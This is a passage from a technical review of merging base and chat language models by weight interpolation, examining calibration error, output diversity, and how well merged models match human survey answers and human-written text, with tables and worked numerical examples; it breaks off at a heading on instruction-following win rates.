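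The chat template could cause a drop in ECE between λ = 1 and λ = 0.9 if Hu and colleagues applied it to the chat models but not to the merged ones. They don't say whether they used one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports the template's effect on MMLU, which has four options per question and is easier than MMLU-Pro. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.066 as a base model, 0.118 as a chat model without the template and 0.167 with it, so the template accounts for about half of the total rise. But that difference of 0.049 is well short of the 0.127 by which Llama's ECE drops between λ = 1 and λ = 0.9 on MMLU-Pro. For Gemma-3-27B, the template adds only 0.023, compared with a drop of 0.137 over the same interval.

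Results past the chat model (λ = 1) also count against this explanation. Hu and colleagues measured ECEs of 0.395, 0.430, 0.533 and 0.548 for Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro at λ = 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1.1. The model at 1.1 is also a merged model, yet its ECE is close to the chat model's. Unless they ran that experiment with different settings, something in the weights changes quickly between 0.9 and 1. Only a finer sweep could show whether that change is a jump, and nobody appears to have published one.

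### Merging methods and model sizes

The choice of merging method makes little difference. At λ = 0.5, Gemma-3-12B has an ECE on MMLU-Pro of 0.265 with SLERP, 0.266 with plain averaging and 0.282 with DARE-TIES. Across the six models for which Hu and colleagues tabulate both, SLERP and plain averaging never differ by more than 0.015 on any benchmark. DARE-TIES differs from SLERP by up to 0.056, in Gemma-3-4B at λ = 0.8. Hu and colleagues report a DARE-TIES density of 0.9 for Gemma-3-12B, so the method drops only a tenth of the weight changes and could hardly have produced a very different path.

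Hu and colleagues conclude that merging becomes more effective and more predictable in larger models. This claim is about accuracy, and it holds best for Gemma on MMLU-Pro, where the best intermediate model beats the chat model by 0.8 percentage points at 4 billion parameters, 4.4 at 12 billion and 4.1 at 27 billion. In Qwen the gains are 1.3, 5.1 and 2.8 points from the smallest model to the largest, so the middle-sized model gains the most.

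They also report that the best λ settles around 0.4 to 0.5 in larger models. Gemma's best values on MMLU-Pro match this range (0.4, 0.4 and 0.5), but Qwen's are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. On GPQA, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma does best at 0.7.

Calibration shows no such trend. At the midpoint, the recovered share on MMLU-Pro is 53% to 60% for the three Gemma models and 78% to 82% for the three Qwen models. Model family matters more than size, perhaps because each developer post-trains its models differently.

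### Do intermediate models beat both parents?

According to the study's abstract, merged models "improve accuracy beyond both parents" while recovering much of the lost calibration. On MMLU-Pro, the accuracy claim holds for six of the seven models.

| Model | Base accuracy | Chat accuracy | Best intermediate accuracy | λ | ECE there | Base ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 30.6% | 0.4 | 0.215 | 0.024 |
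| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 44.3% | 0.4 | 0.219 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 29.4% | 0.8 | 0.152 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 37.8% | 0.9 | 0.267 | 0.044 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 45.8% | 0.7 | 0.192 | 0.063 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% | 37.7% | 37.7% | 0.9 | 0.064 | 0.059 |

MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so the standard error of each score is roughly half a point. Gains of two points or more over the better parent are therefore real. The gains of less than a point in the smallest Gemma and Qwen models could be luck, especially since each is the best of nine tries.

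GPQA is a weaker test because even its largest version has only 546 questions, which gives a standard error of about two points. For every model, the merge at some λ beats both parents, but never by more than 1.9 points. On BBH, the 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma chat models beat all of their SLERP merges, and only the two larger Qwen models have merges that beat both parents by more than half a point.

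The advantage disappears when the model has to write out a solution. Hu and colleagues found that no SLERP merge scored above its chat model on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. At λ = 0.4, where Gemma-3-12B does best on MMLU-Pro, it solves 38.8% of these problems, compared with 55.8% for the chat model. Qwen2.5-3B drops from 37.5% to 25.3% over the first tenth of the path, while gaining five points on MMLU-Pro.

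Hu and colleagues claim only a partial recovery of calibration, and their merged models are generally not better calibrated than both parents. Their table contains 189 combinations of model, benchmark and intermediate λ for SLERP. ECE is lower than the chat model's in 188 of them, but it is higher than the base model's in 173, equal to it in three and lower in 13. Those 13 include Llama on MMLU-Pro from λ = 0.1 to 0.7 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma on BBH at λ = 0.1 and 0.2. Only one combination, Qwen2.5-1.5B on GPQA at λ = 0.1, beats both parents on both accuracy and ECE, and its margins are well within the noise.

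Merged models are usually more accurate and better calibrated than the chat model, and more accurate but less well calibrated than the base model. Whether the second tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the use. At λ = 0.4, Gemma-3-12B answers two more questions in a hundred correctly than its base model, but its ECE is nine times as high. The study doesn't report a score that combines accuracy and calibration, such as log loss, which would help to weigh the two.

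A useful baseline for merging is to choose between the base and chat models by coin toss for each question. This would give the average of their accuracies and at most the average of their ECEs. For Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro, the coin toss would give an accuracy of 41.1% and an ECE of at most 0.279. The merged model at λ = 0.5 reaches 44.1% and 0.265, so merging improves accuracy over the coin toss but hardly improves calibration. For Qwen2.5-7B, merging improves both, with an ECE of 0.148 compared with at most 0.257 for the coin toss.

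### Temperature scaling as a rival

Like merging, temperature scaling can repair calibration with little compute. It picks the temperature T that minimises log loss on questions with known answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried different temperatures on a model that Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but setting T = 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could repair.

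Hu and colleagues did not run temperature scaling on their models. They say they prefer merging because temperature scaling cannot raise accuracy, needs labelled examples for each task, and adjusts confidence scores without improving open-ended text, whereas merging also makes text more varied.

The first point is correct, but one can use both methods by merging a model for accuracy and then fitting a temperature to correct its remaining overconfidence. The second point is weaker than it looks, because Kadavath and colleagues used one temperature for all three evaluations, and finding the best λ also takes labelled examples, since it ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 on MMLU-Pro alone. Merging needs no labels only with a default such as λ = 0.5.

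Some methods fit a temperature without labels by using the base model as the reference. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) starts by choosing the T that brings the chat model's confidence closest to the base model's. This overcorrects and leaves the chat model underconfident, which the paper attributes to questions on which the two models choose different answers. *DiCal* (2026) also learns a single temperature from the base model, but it uses both the final output and how predictions develop inside the network.

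*BaseCal* (2026) keeps the chat model's answer but uses the base model's confidence in it. This gives an average ECE of 0.164, or 0.186 in a version that avoids running the base model a second time. On MMLU and TriviaQA, it performs comparably to temperature scaling with labels.

Like merging, these methods need the base model, but they leave the chat model's weights unchanged, so the model keeps all of its ability to follow instructions. They are the better choice for someone who only wants reliable confidence on questions with short answers. The reasons to merge instead are the extra accuracy and the effect on longer text.

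In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) directly compare merging with temperature scaling, which is rare, although they don't use chat models. They fine-tuned six Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models on the models' own solutions to maths problems, using two methods. STaR trains only on correct solutions, while EpiCaR also trains the model to judge whether its solutions are correct. They then repaired each of the twelve resulting models in two separate ways, by merging it with its starting model and by fitting a temperature on 500 labelled problems. Temperature scaling gave the lower ECE in all twelve cases. For Qwen-3-4B trained with STaR, ECE was 0.273 before repair, 0.240 after merging and 0.154 after temperature scaling. The comparison is a little unfair to merging, because Yeom and colleagues seem to have picked the merging weight λ mainly for accuracy, and a λ closer to the starting model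 would have lowered ECE further in this case.

### Beyond multiple choice

Yeom and colleagues also ran what seems to be the only other calibration sweep of a generative language model published in 2025 or 2026. They varied λ in steps of 0.2, where λ = 1 is the fine-tuned model. Each model wrote a solution and then answered yes or no to whether the solution was correct. Its confidence was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

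Qwen-3-4B trained with STaR is the only model in which ordinary fine-tuning clearly damaged calibration. Its ECE falls from 0.273 at λ = 1 to 0.240, 0.191, 0.143, 0.102 and 0.093. The first fifth of the path recovers 18% of the gap, close to the 20% that a straight line would give, without the large initial drop that Hu and colleagues found. The difference may be because this fine-tuning was much lighter than a developer's full post-training.

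In the models trained with EpiCaR, fine-tuning often improved calibration, and merging then undid the improvement. Llama-3-3B's ECE rises from 0.108 at λ = 1 to 0.167, 0.237, 0.301, 0.353 and 0.376 as its weights move back toward the starting model. This fits the simpler explanation that a merged model takes on the calibration of whichever parent it is closer to, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that averaging weights improves calibration in itself. However, Llama-3-3B solves fewer than 9% of the problems, so its ECE mostly reflects how often it wrongly answers "yes".

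Even the simpler account has exceptions. Qwen-3-4B trained with EpiCaR has an ECE of 0.137 at one end of the path and 0.093 at the other, but 0.176 at λ = 0.8. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) found more variation in a text encoder that outputs decisions instead of text. ECE ranged from 0.029 to 0.312 between the released weights and a fine-tuned version, which itself had an ECE of 0.040. Every merged model there used the temperature stored with the fine-tuned one, which may explain part of the variation. Anyone who combines merging with temperature scaling should therefore fit T again after changing λ.

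The only calibration evidence for the path from a base model to a released chat model is ECE on multiple-choice questions. Comparisons of the endpoints suggest that some of this evidence would carry over to answers in the model's own words. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) examines whether a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer, regardless of phrasing, matches how often it is right. Base models were well calibrated by this measure, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Among three Mistral-7B models, the base model and one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than one that also had preference training, which was badly miscalibrated.

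The same paper found that base models were also poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering maths questions. In that setting, moving a chat model's weights toward its base model brings them closer to those of another poorly calibrated model.

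## Output diversity measured along the path

Hu and colleagues ran merged versions of Gemma-3-12B on NoveltyBench to see whether diversity returns along with calibration. This seems to be the only published measurement of output diversity at many values of λ between a base model and its released chat model.

### The NoveltyBench sweep

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 prompts to which different people would give different answers. Hu and colleagues used only the curated subset, 100 prompts that the benchmark's creators chose by hand. The subset covers random choices (such as rolling an imaginary 20-sided die), factual questions with many right answers (such as naming a capital city in Africa), creative writing and opinions.

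In the standard procedure, a model answers each prompt ten times at temperature 1. Two answers are distinct if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names does not count as distinct. A classifier makes this judgement, and the distinctness score is the number of distinct answers it finds among the ten. The researchers trained the classifier on 1,000 pairs of answers they had labelled, and it agreed with their labels on 79 of 100 further pairs.

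Utility assumes a user who reads the answers in order and asks for another with probability 0.8 each time. A repeated idea is worth nothing to this user, and a new one is worth its quality u, which a reward model grades from 1 to 10:

utility = 0.224 × Σ 0.8^(i − 1) × new_i × u_i, summed over the ten answers,

where new_i is 1 if answer i contains a new idea and 0 otherwise. Ten different perfect answers score 10, while one perfect answer given ten times scores 2.24.

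In Hu and colleagues' results, the chat model is at the low end of distinctness and the base model, whose outputs they call "diffuse", is at the high end. The axes of their plot run from about 2 to 9 for distinctness and from about 0.9 to 1.7 for utility. They report that merging gives better combinations of the two scores than either parent, with a "sweet spot" where both are high. They don't tabulate the points or give the sweet spot's λ in the text, so recovered shares can't be calculated from published figures.

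The utility scores are well below those of the 20 chat models that Zhang and colleagues tested on the full benchmark, which ranged from 2.36 to 4.63. If Hu and colleagues used the same quality scale, a model with nine distinct answers and a utility of at most 1.7 would have an average quality of about 2 out of 10. A set-up choice such as a limit on answer length could also have lowered the scores, but the paper doesn't give its sampling settings.

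A high distinctness score is not always a good sign either. Ten rolls of a fair 20-sided die give 8.0 different numbers on average, so a model that scores 9 on that prompt is probably not picking numbers the way a fair die would. The classifier was also trained on chat models' answers, so its classifications of a base model's rambling answers are less certain.

### Counting only valid answers

Some of a base model's variety comes from text that doesn't answer the prompt. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), samples from the base version of Llama-3-8B contained 3.15 times as many different meanings as samples from the chat version, but the chat version's average quality score was 5.95 times as high. Neither ratio measures how many good ideas a user would get from each model.

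In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote 108 programming prompts that specify the input but let the model decide what the program does with it. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input, and two programs are the same if they return the same outputs. The diversity score is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of samples.

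The base model appeared the most diverse of three Llama-3.1 models by embedding distance, although very few of its programs were valid. When the measure also accounted for validity, models with preference training scored higher than base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning. Their valid programs were less varied, but they wrote so many more that they produced more different valid programs in total.

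Shypula and colleagues also define a pairwise version of the score, which would be a poor choice for the interpolation path. As printed, its formula counts a working program and a broken one as a fully different pair. A model that wrote the same working program five times and broken code five times would score 0.56 out of 1, even though it produced only one distinct working program.

The share of a base model's extra diversity that consists of errors depends on the task. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, an open model family with a released checkpoint for each stage of post-training. They drew 16 answers per prompt and measured embedding distance among all the answers, then among only the correct ones. If post-trained models are still less diverse than base models when only correct answers are counted, post-training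 has narrowed the range of good answers as well as removing bad ones.

| Task | Share of the diversity loss that persists among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% |
| Maths problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

These comparisons cover only the endpoints, but they suggest that the same rise in diversity could mean different things on different benchmarks as the weights move back toward the base model. On HumanEval, a large rise in embedding distance could come almost entirely from new kinds of incorrect output, while on IFEval most of it could come from variety among valid responses.

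Creative writing has no answer key, and whether diversity rises or falls depends on the measure. On a set of story prompts, post-training lowered Olmo's effective number of different stories from 6.9 to about 2.6. For the version trained to reason before answering, average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, but a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A sweep that relied on word sequences could therefore show diversity falling as the weights move toward the base model. A judge model preferred the post-trained stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so the loss of variety came with a large gain in quality.

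### A worked example of the path

Valid diversity and raw diversity can have differently shaped curves even if averaging the weights simply averages the logits. Suppose a prompt has 20 valid answers and 100 off-task continuations. The chat model assigns a probability of 0.94 to its favourite answer, 0.003 to each other valid answer and 0.00003 to each off-task continuation. The corresponding probabilities in the base model are 0.10, 0.02 and 0.0052.

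Each answer in the table counts as a single choice, and the values are averages for ten samples. Utility follows the NoveltyBench formula, with a quality of 8 for valid answers and 1 for off-task text. In the last row, each sample comes from either the base or the chat model, chosen by coin toss.

| Model | Off-task samples | Distinct outputs | Distinct valid answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
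| λ = 1 | 0.3% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| λ = 0.75 | 2% | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| λ = 0.5 | 8% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| λ = 0.25 | 26% | 7.4 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| λ = 0 | 52% | 9.2 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Coin toss | 26% | 5.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Raw diversity rises all the way to the base model, but at the midpoint it has recovered only 39% of the gap between the two parents, while valid diversity has recovered 87%. Valid diversity is higher at λ = 0.25 than in either parent, then falls closer to the base model because off-task text replaces valid answers. If the base model rarely produced off-task text, this peak would be closer to λ = 0.

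Utility also peaks between the parents, although the example does not make a merged model's individual answers better than the chat model's. A peak like the one Hu and colleagues report could therefore arise just because novelty increases along the path while quality declines.

The coin toss is a harder baseline to beat than the straight line between the parents' scores. In the example, the coin toss reaches a utility of 3.5, while the line gives 3.2 at the same level of distinctness. The coin toss does better because a repeated idea adds no utility, so replacing some of the chat model's repetitions with base samples loses little utility. Hu and colleagues don't report this baseline. In the example, the merged model still beats it. At λ = 0.25 the merged model goes off task as often as the coin toss does, but it finds 4.8 valid answers instead of 3.1, because the chat model's very low probabilities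 for off-task text keep that text rare while the other valid answers become more likely.

### Hindsight merging and what pass@k can show

Veselovsky, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Merging*, average a fine-tuned model with an earlier checkpoint from its training to restore entropy. They report that the merged models regain some of the base model's diversity and still follow instructions well. Across a series of models, the merged versions' pass@10 on a coding benchmark was 20 to 50% higher than that of the instruction-tuned models. If these are relative gains, a pass@10 of 40% would rise to between 48% and 60%.

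The choice of earlier checkpoint should matter a lot for how much diversity merging recovers. In the Olmo models that Karouzos and colleagues studied, the version trained to reason before answering kept 38% of the base model's embedding distance after supervised fine-tuning and still had 38% at the end of post-training. Averaging the final model with the supervised checkpoint would probably recover little diversity. The ordinary chat version fell from 62% after supervised fine-tuning to 34% at the end, so the same merge could recover more.

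The gain in pass@10 could come from more varied programs or from a higher chance of success on each attempt. If a model's chance of solving each problem rose from 5% to 7% per attempt, its pass@10 would rise from 40% to 52%, a relative gain of 29%, even if all its correct programs were identical. Pass@1 helps to distinguish the two explanations, because if pass@10 rises and pass@1 doesn't, the model's successes must be spread more evenly over the problems.

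Pass@k barely distinguishes models when their scores are near the ceiling. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all the Olmo models reach a pass@16 of 94 to 97%, even though the base model gets only 56% right with greedy decoding and the reasoning version gets 93%. The ranking can also reverse with more samples. On HumanEval, the reasoning version leads the ordinary chat version on the first attempt (87.7% to 81.2%) but trails it at pass@16 (95.7% to 98.2%).

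Comparing models with equal accuracy is more informative. Karouzos and colleagues found two Olmo models that each solve about 49% of a set of algebra problems. One had twice as much diversity among its correct solutions, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the other. They attribute the larger gain to the more varied correct solutions. But all correct solutions to one of these problems have the same final answer, so they count as votes for that answer however much they differ. The larger gain may be due more to the model's wrong answers differing from one another, which split their votes.

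Varied wrong answers can also be useful when there is a checker, because each new answer to an unsolved question is another chance to be right. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduces the number of different final answers per question, even on questions the model hasn't yet solved. Over a long run, training eventually solved fewer of its practice questions than the same number of samples from the starting model.

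### Does diversity return gradually?

Hindsight merging can restore output diversity, but its comparison with the unmerged model doesn't show how quickly diversity returns as the weights move toward the base model. Other work studies different paths. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages early and late checkpoints of a fine-tuning run in many proportions, and *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores whole layers to their pre-trained weights. Hu and colleagues' plot for one model is therefore the only direct evidence about the path between a base model and its released chat model.

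Hu and colleagues mention no jump in diversity. The number of distinct answers rises by about seven over their ten steps, which would be 0.7 per step if the rise were even. Logit averaging also predicts a gradual return, though an average over 100 prompts could hide abrupt changes in individual ones.

The first step could be larger, because the mean confidence of Gemma-3-12B on GPQA drops from about 0.93 to at most 0.80 in the first tenth of the path. If the probability of the favourite answer to an open-ended prompt dropped from 0.93 to 0.80, and nine alternatives were equally likely, ten samples would contain 2.8 different answers on average instead of 1.7. Variety probably returns gradually over most of the path, but some may return quickly near the chat model.

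## Match to human text and human answers

A model's output can become more varied without becoming more like people's. A model can match people by predicting text they wrote, one token at a time, or by reproducing the spread of answers a group gives to a question. Pre-training directly optimises token prediction. To reproduce a group's answers, the model must also recognise that it faces a question and take into account who is answering. A base model might predict the next word of a forum post about nuclear power very well but be unable to use that knowledge to estimate the share of Brazilians who support nuclear power.

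### How SimBench scores a match

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions that people had already answered, including opinion surveys, personality tests, gambles and moral dilemmas. The target for each question is the share of a group that chose each option, and the prompt describes the group. The score uses total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

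S = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, uniform)).

A perfect match scores 100, giving every option the same probability scores 0, and a model that does worse than that scores below 0. The benchmark averages the denominator over the whole dataset, because the denominator would be zero for any question on which people split evenly. The best of the 45 models in the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

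The benchmark measures base and chat models differently. For a base model, the researchers read the probability of each answer letter. They ask a chat model to write down what percentage of the group would choose each option, because its letter probabilities match people much worse, often scoring far below 0. Letter probabilities show how the model's own answers would spread over many samples, while written percentages are its predictions about other people. A chat model could write "70% and 30%" and still pick the first option every time when answering for itself.

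### A peak between the parents

In their merging study, Hu and colleagues report a SimBench score of 7.7 for the base model, 18.2 for the chat model and 20.4 for the best merged model. They don't say which model they used or which λ gave the best merge. The model is probably Gemma-3-12B, because they also used it for NoveltyBench and its scores in the original SimBench results are similar (7.66 for the base model and 18.62 for the chat model).

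The recovered share is misleading here because the base model scores lower than the chat model. The best merge beats the chat model by 2.2 points, yet its recovered share would be −21%. The leading models' scores have standard errors of about half a point on the full benchmark of about 13,500 questions. If the merging study used the full benchmark, the gain is probably real, although picking the best of several merges exaggerates it somewhat.

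Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to restored calibration, but it could also come from better use of knowledge. Merged versions of Gemma-3-12B answer more MMLU-Pro questions correctly than either parent, and across eight models Hu, Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between MMLU-Pro and SimBench scores. The merging study also doesn't report how it obtained answers from the merged models. The chat model's score of 18.2 suggests that it gave its answers as written percentages. If the merged models did too, the peak shows that they predict people's answers better, but it is little evidence of whether their own answers vary as people's do.

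The base model sometimes does at least as well as the chat model. The original benchmark results include both the base and chat versions of six models that Hu and colleagues merged.

| Model | Base score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.65 | −1.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.66 | 18.62 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.53 | 18.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.84 | −12.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.75 | 6.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.12 | −0.15 |

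The base model does better in four of the six comparisons. Chat models usually do better above about 10 billion parameters, while base models often do better at smaller sizes. For Qwen2.5-3B, moving toward the base model could improve the match along most of the path, so a single peak in one Gemma model does not reliably indicate the best λ for other models.

### Too flat as well as too narrow

A peak between the parents would make sense if the chat model's answers were too concentrated and the base model's too spread out. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure both errors with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. For a distribution p over options, it is C(p) = Σ p(a)². Their collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by that of the people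 it should match. A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means over-dispersion. At R = 2, the model effectively chooses among half as many options as people do.

If q is the model's distribution and b = q − p is its error, then

C(q) − C(p) = Σ b(a)² + 2 Σ p(a)b(a).

The first term is never negative, so any error pushes the model toward more collisions. The second term is negative when the model takes probability away from popular options, and it can outweigh the first. Error alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model is too narrow or too flat.

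Suppose 60% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C. The table shows an overconfident chat model, a nearly uniform base model and two ways of combining them. One is a merged model, calculated on the assumption that averaging the two models' weights also averages their logits. The other is a coin toss that picks one of the two models for each answer. The denominator of the SimBench score is the distance between the human answers and a uniform distribution on this question.

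| Source of answers | A | B | C | SimBench score | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100 | 1 |
| Chat model | 80% | 15% | 5% | 25 | 1.45 |
| Merged, λ = 0.5 | 60.6% | 25.5% | 13.8% | 83 | 0.98 |
| Coin toss | 58% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 72 | 0.93 |
| Base model | 36% | 34% | 30% | 10 | 0.73 |

Both combinations do much better than either parent because the parents err in opposite directions. A merged model that beats its parents on SimBench may therefore do no more than averaging their predictions would. Hu and colleagues don't report that baseline.

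The real peak is only 20.4, so most of the mismatch remains even at the best λ. One likely reason is that the models favor different options than people do. R doesn't measure this, since a model that gives A 10% and C 60% would also have R = 1. Another likely reason is that different questions need different values of λ, and a sweep applies the same λ to all of them.

SimBench results support the second reason. Hu, Baumann and colleagues compared 13 pairs of base and chat models on questions grouped by the entropy of people's answers, on a scale where 1 is an even split. On questions where people largely agree, the chat models scored up to 40 points higher. Their advantage shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew (r = −0.94) and vanished at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a two-option question is roughly a 76–24 split. Above that, the base models did better. A nearly flat prediction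 automatically fits a divided group, so a model can do well on these questions without any insight into people's disagreements.

There is less direct evidence that pre-trained base models are over-dispersed on such questions. Skobelev and colleagues' "base" models are chat models before further fine-tuning. On three large social surveys, three of the four had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were too narrow. On programming problems, where the measure was the programs' structural similarity, the four ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so over-dispersion can occur even after post-training, depending on the task.

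Fine-tuning on people's own answers raised median ratios that were below 1 and lowered those that were above it. With enough examples, all four models came close to 1 on all three surveys. Unlike merging, this requires training data from the group in question. But merging can only produce models on the line between two fixed parents, and it may be that no point on that line matches people.

### Does the base model understand the question?

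A model can also produce a flat distribution because it hasn't inferred the task from the prompt. The base models in SimBench followed the answer format. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the smallest, put 98% of its probability on the listed options. But the prompt contained only a description of the group, the question and an instruction to choose an option, with no solved examples. A base model could continue it with a plausible letter without using the group description, or treat an opinion question as an exam question with a correct answer.

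Hu, Baumann and colleagues tried to separate the effects of instruction tuning with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. The part that passed through the reduction in the model's entropy was −1.74 points. The rest was +6.46 points, which they attribute to better instruction following. However, every chat model in the comparison wrote percentages and every base model supplied letter probabilities, so the +6.46 may include the benefit of switching methods.

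Specialised fine-tuning is separate evidence that base models contain more information about people than a plain prompt brings out. Centaur is the Llama-3.1-70B base model fine-tuned on people's behaviour in psychology experiments. It scores 8.5 on SimBench, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for the chat model. Minitaur, the 8-billion-parameter counterpart, scores 14.5, compared with 4.1 for its base model and −0.2 for the chat model. According to Hu, Baumann and colleagues, this kind of training preserves the base model's ability to represent divided opinion. A merge near the chat end might combine some of that ability with the chat model's ability to interpret the task, which would also produce a peak between the two models.

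### Predicting human text

Log loss on what people actually wrote or chose links the two ways of matching people. The KL divergence from people's distribution p to the model's distribution q is the model's log loss minus the lowest log loss any model could reach. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q).

A model that predicts people's answers almost as well as possible must repeat itself about as often as they do. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation distance to √(KL/2), applied to pairs of independent answers, which have twice the KL divergence of single answers. With natural logarithms, an excess log loss of 0.04 on a one-token answer limits the gap in collision probability (the chance that two answers match) to 0.2. The bound becomes uninformative for long texts because the excess adds up over tokens. A 500-token story with an excess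 of 0.01 per token has a total excess of 5, which puts the bound above 1, the largest gap possible.

Entropy calibration, in which a model's entropy equals its log loss on human text, gives a usable test for long text. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang write this condition for a model q as

E[−log q(text)] over the model's own text = E[−log q(text)] over human text.

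If entropy is higher than log loss, the text tends to become incoherent. If it is lower, the text tends to become repetitive.

The tests covered four model families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems. Each model was given 128 tokens of human-written context to continue, plus the prompt for stories and programs. The base models' log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly along a passage, but the entropy of their own continuations kept rising. In training, a model predicts each token from human text, but in generation its predictions also depend on its own earlier tokens, and one odd choice makes the next more likely.

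Base models are over-dispersed in long text, even though their expected calibration error on multiple-choice questions is low. The error on long text falls slowly as models get larger. In the two newer families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, the error on prose falls roughly as size to the power −0.13, so a model ten times larger has about 26% less error. For code the exponent is about −0.35, so the same increase in size reduces the error by about 55%.

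Instruction tuning lowers entropy and raises log loss. Both effects are bigger in larger Qwen2.5 models, but not reliably so in the other families. In the largest models, entropy ends up too low. Sampling the base model at a temperature below 1 also lowers entropy and raises log loss, but the temperature that balances the two is similar across model sizes. On this measure, instruction tuning makes long text coherent but reduces coverage of what people write.

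These results compare only the base and chat models. But if entropy is above log loss in the base model and below it in the chat model, and both change continuously with λ, they must be equal at some intermediate λ. The model at that λ would be entropy calibrated, but it might still predict human text poorly, because its log loss could be well above the base model's.

### What a sweep would show

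If averaging weights averages logits, the log loss on human text follows from the two parents:

L(λ) = (1 − λ) × L_base + λ × L_chat + E[log Z(λ)],

where Z(λ) is the sum over possible next tokens of p_base^(1 − λ) × p_chat^λ. Z(λ) is never more than 1, so its logarithm is never positive and the loss never rises above the straight line between the parents. The curve is also convex, which means that if the chat model has the higher loss, the fastest improvement should come in the first steps away from it.

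Suppose people continue a sentence with A or B equally often. The base model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the chat model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. At λ = 0.5, log loss has moved 66% of the way from the chat model's value back to the base model's, but entropy has moved only 39%. In this case, fit to human text would recover faster than variety.

No study seems to have measured log loss on human text along the whole path from the base model to the chat model. Hu and colleagues don't measure it. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) comes closer, averaging the weights of models from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback in varying proportions. Its main results plot reward against scores for reading comprehension, common-sense questions and French-to-English translation, and plain averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all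 the alternatives tried. The translation score, BLEU, counts word sequences shared with a human translation, but it doesn't show whether a model covers the range of things people might write. Hu and colleagues describe the study as also using held-out perplexity, the exponential of log loss per token, but its path began at a model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, so it would leave out the first part of the path from the base model.

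A direct test would take little computation. For a pair such as Gemma-3-12B, researchers could measure log loss on the same human texts at λ = 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, with steps of 0.01 between 0.9 and 1, where ECE drops sharply. The texts should postdate both models' training data, so that memorisation doesn't lower either parent's log loss. At each λ, the model would also continue several thousand passages at temperature 1, so that researchers could measure its entropy and its score on MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones. If entropy rises, the added variety is the kind found in human writing if log loss also falls, and mostly noise if it doesn't.

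A chat model may predict a web page badly because it was trained to write an assistant's replies, even if it could represent the variety in people's replies well. The sweep should therefore include answers that people wrote to requests, with and without the chat template. For SimBench, it would need both the probabilities each merged model assigns to the answer letters and the percentages the model writes out, with separate scores for questions on which people agree and questions on which they are divided.

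## How instruction following and safety behaviour are lost

Better calibration and more varied output are of little use if the model stops following instructions. Two groups have measured how much instruction following a chat model loses as its weights are moved back toward its base model, and their results seem at first to conflict. İrsoy and colleagues found that the AlpacaEval win rate of some large models barely changes until λ is well below 1, while Hu and colleagues found that one model loses almost half of its IFEval score in the first tenth of the path.

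### Win rates on AlpacaEval

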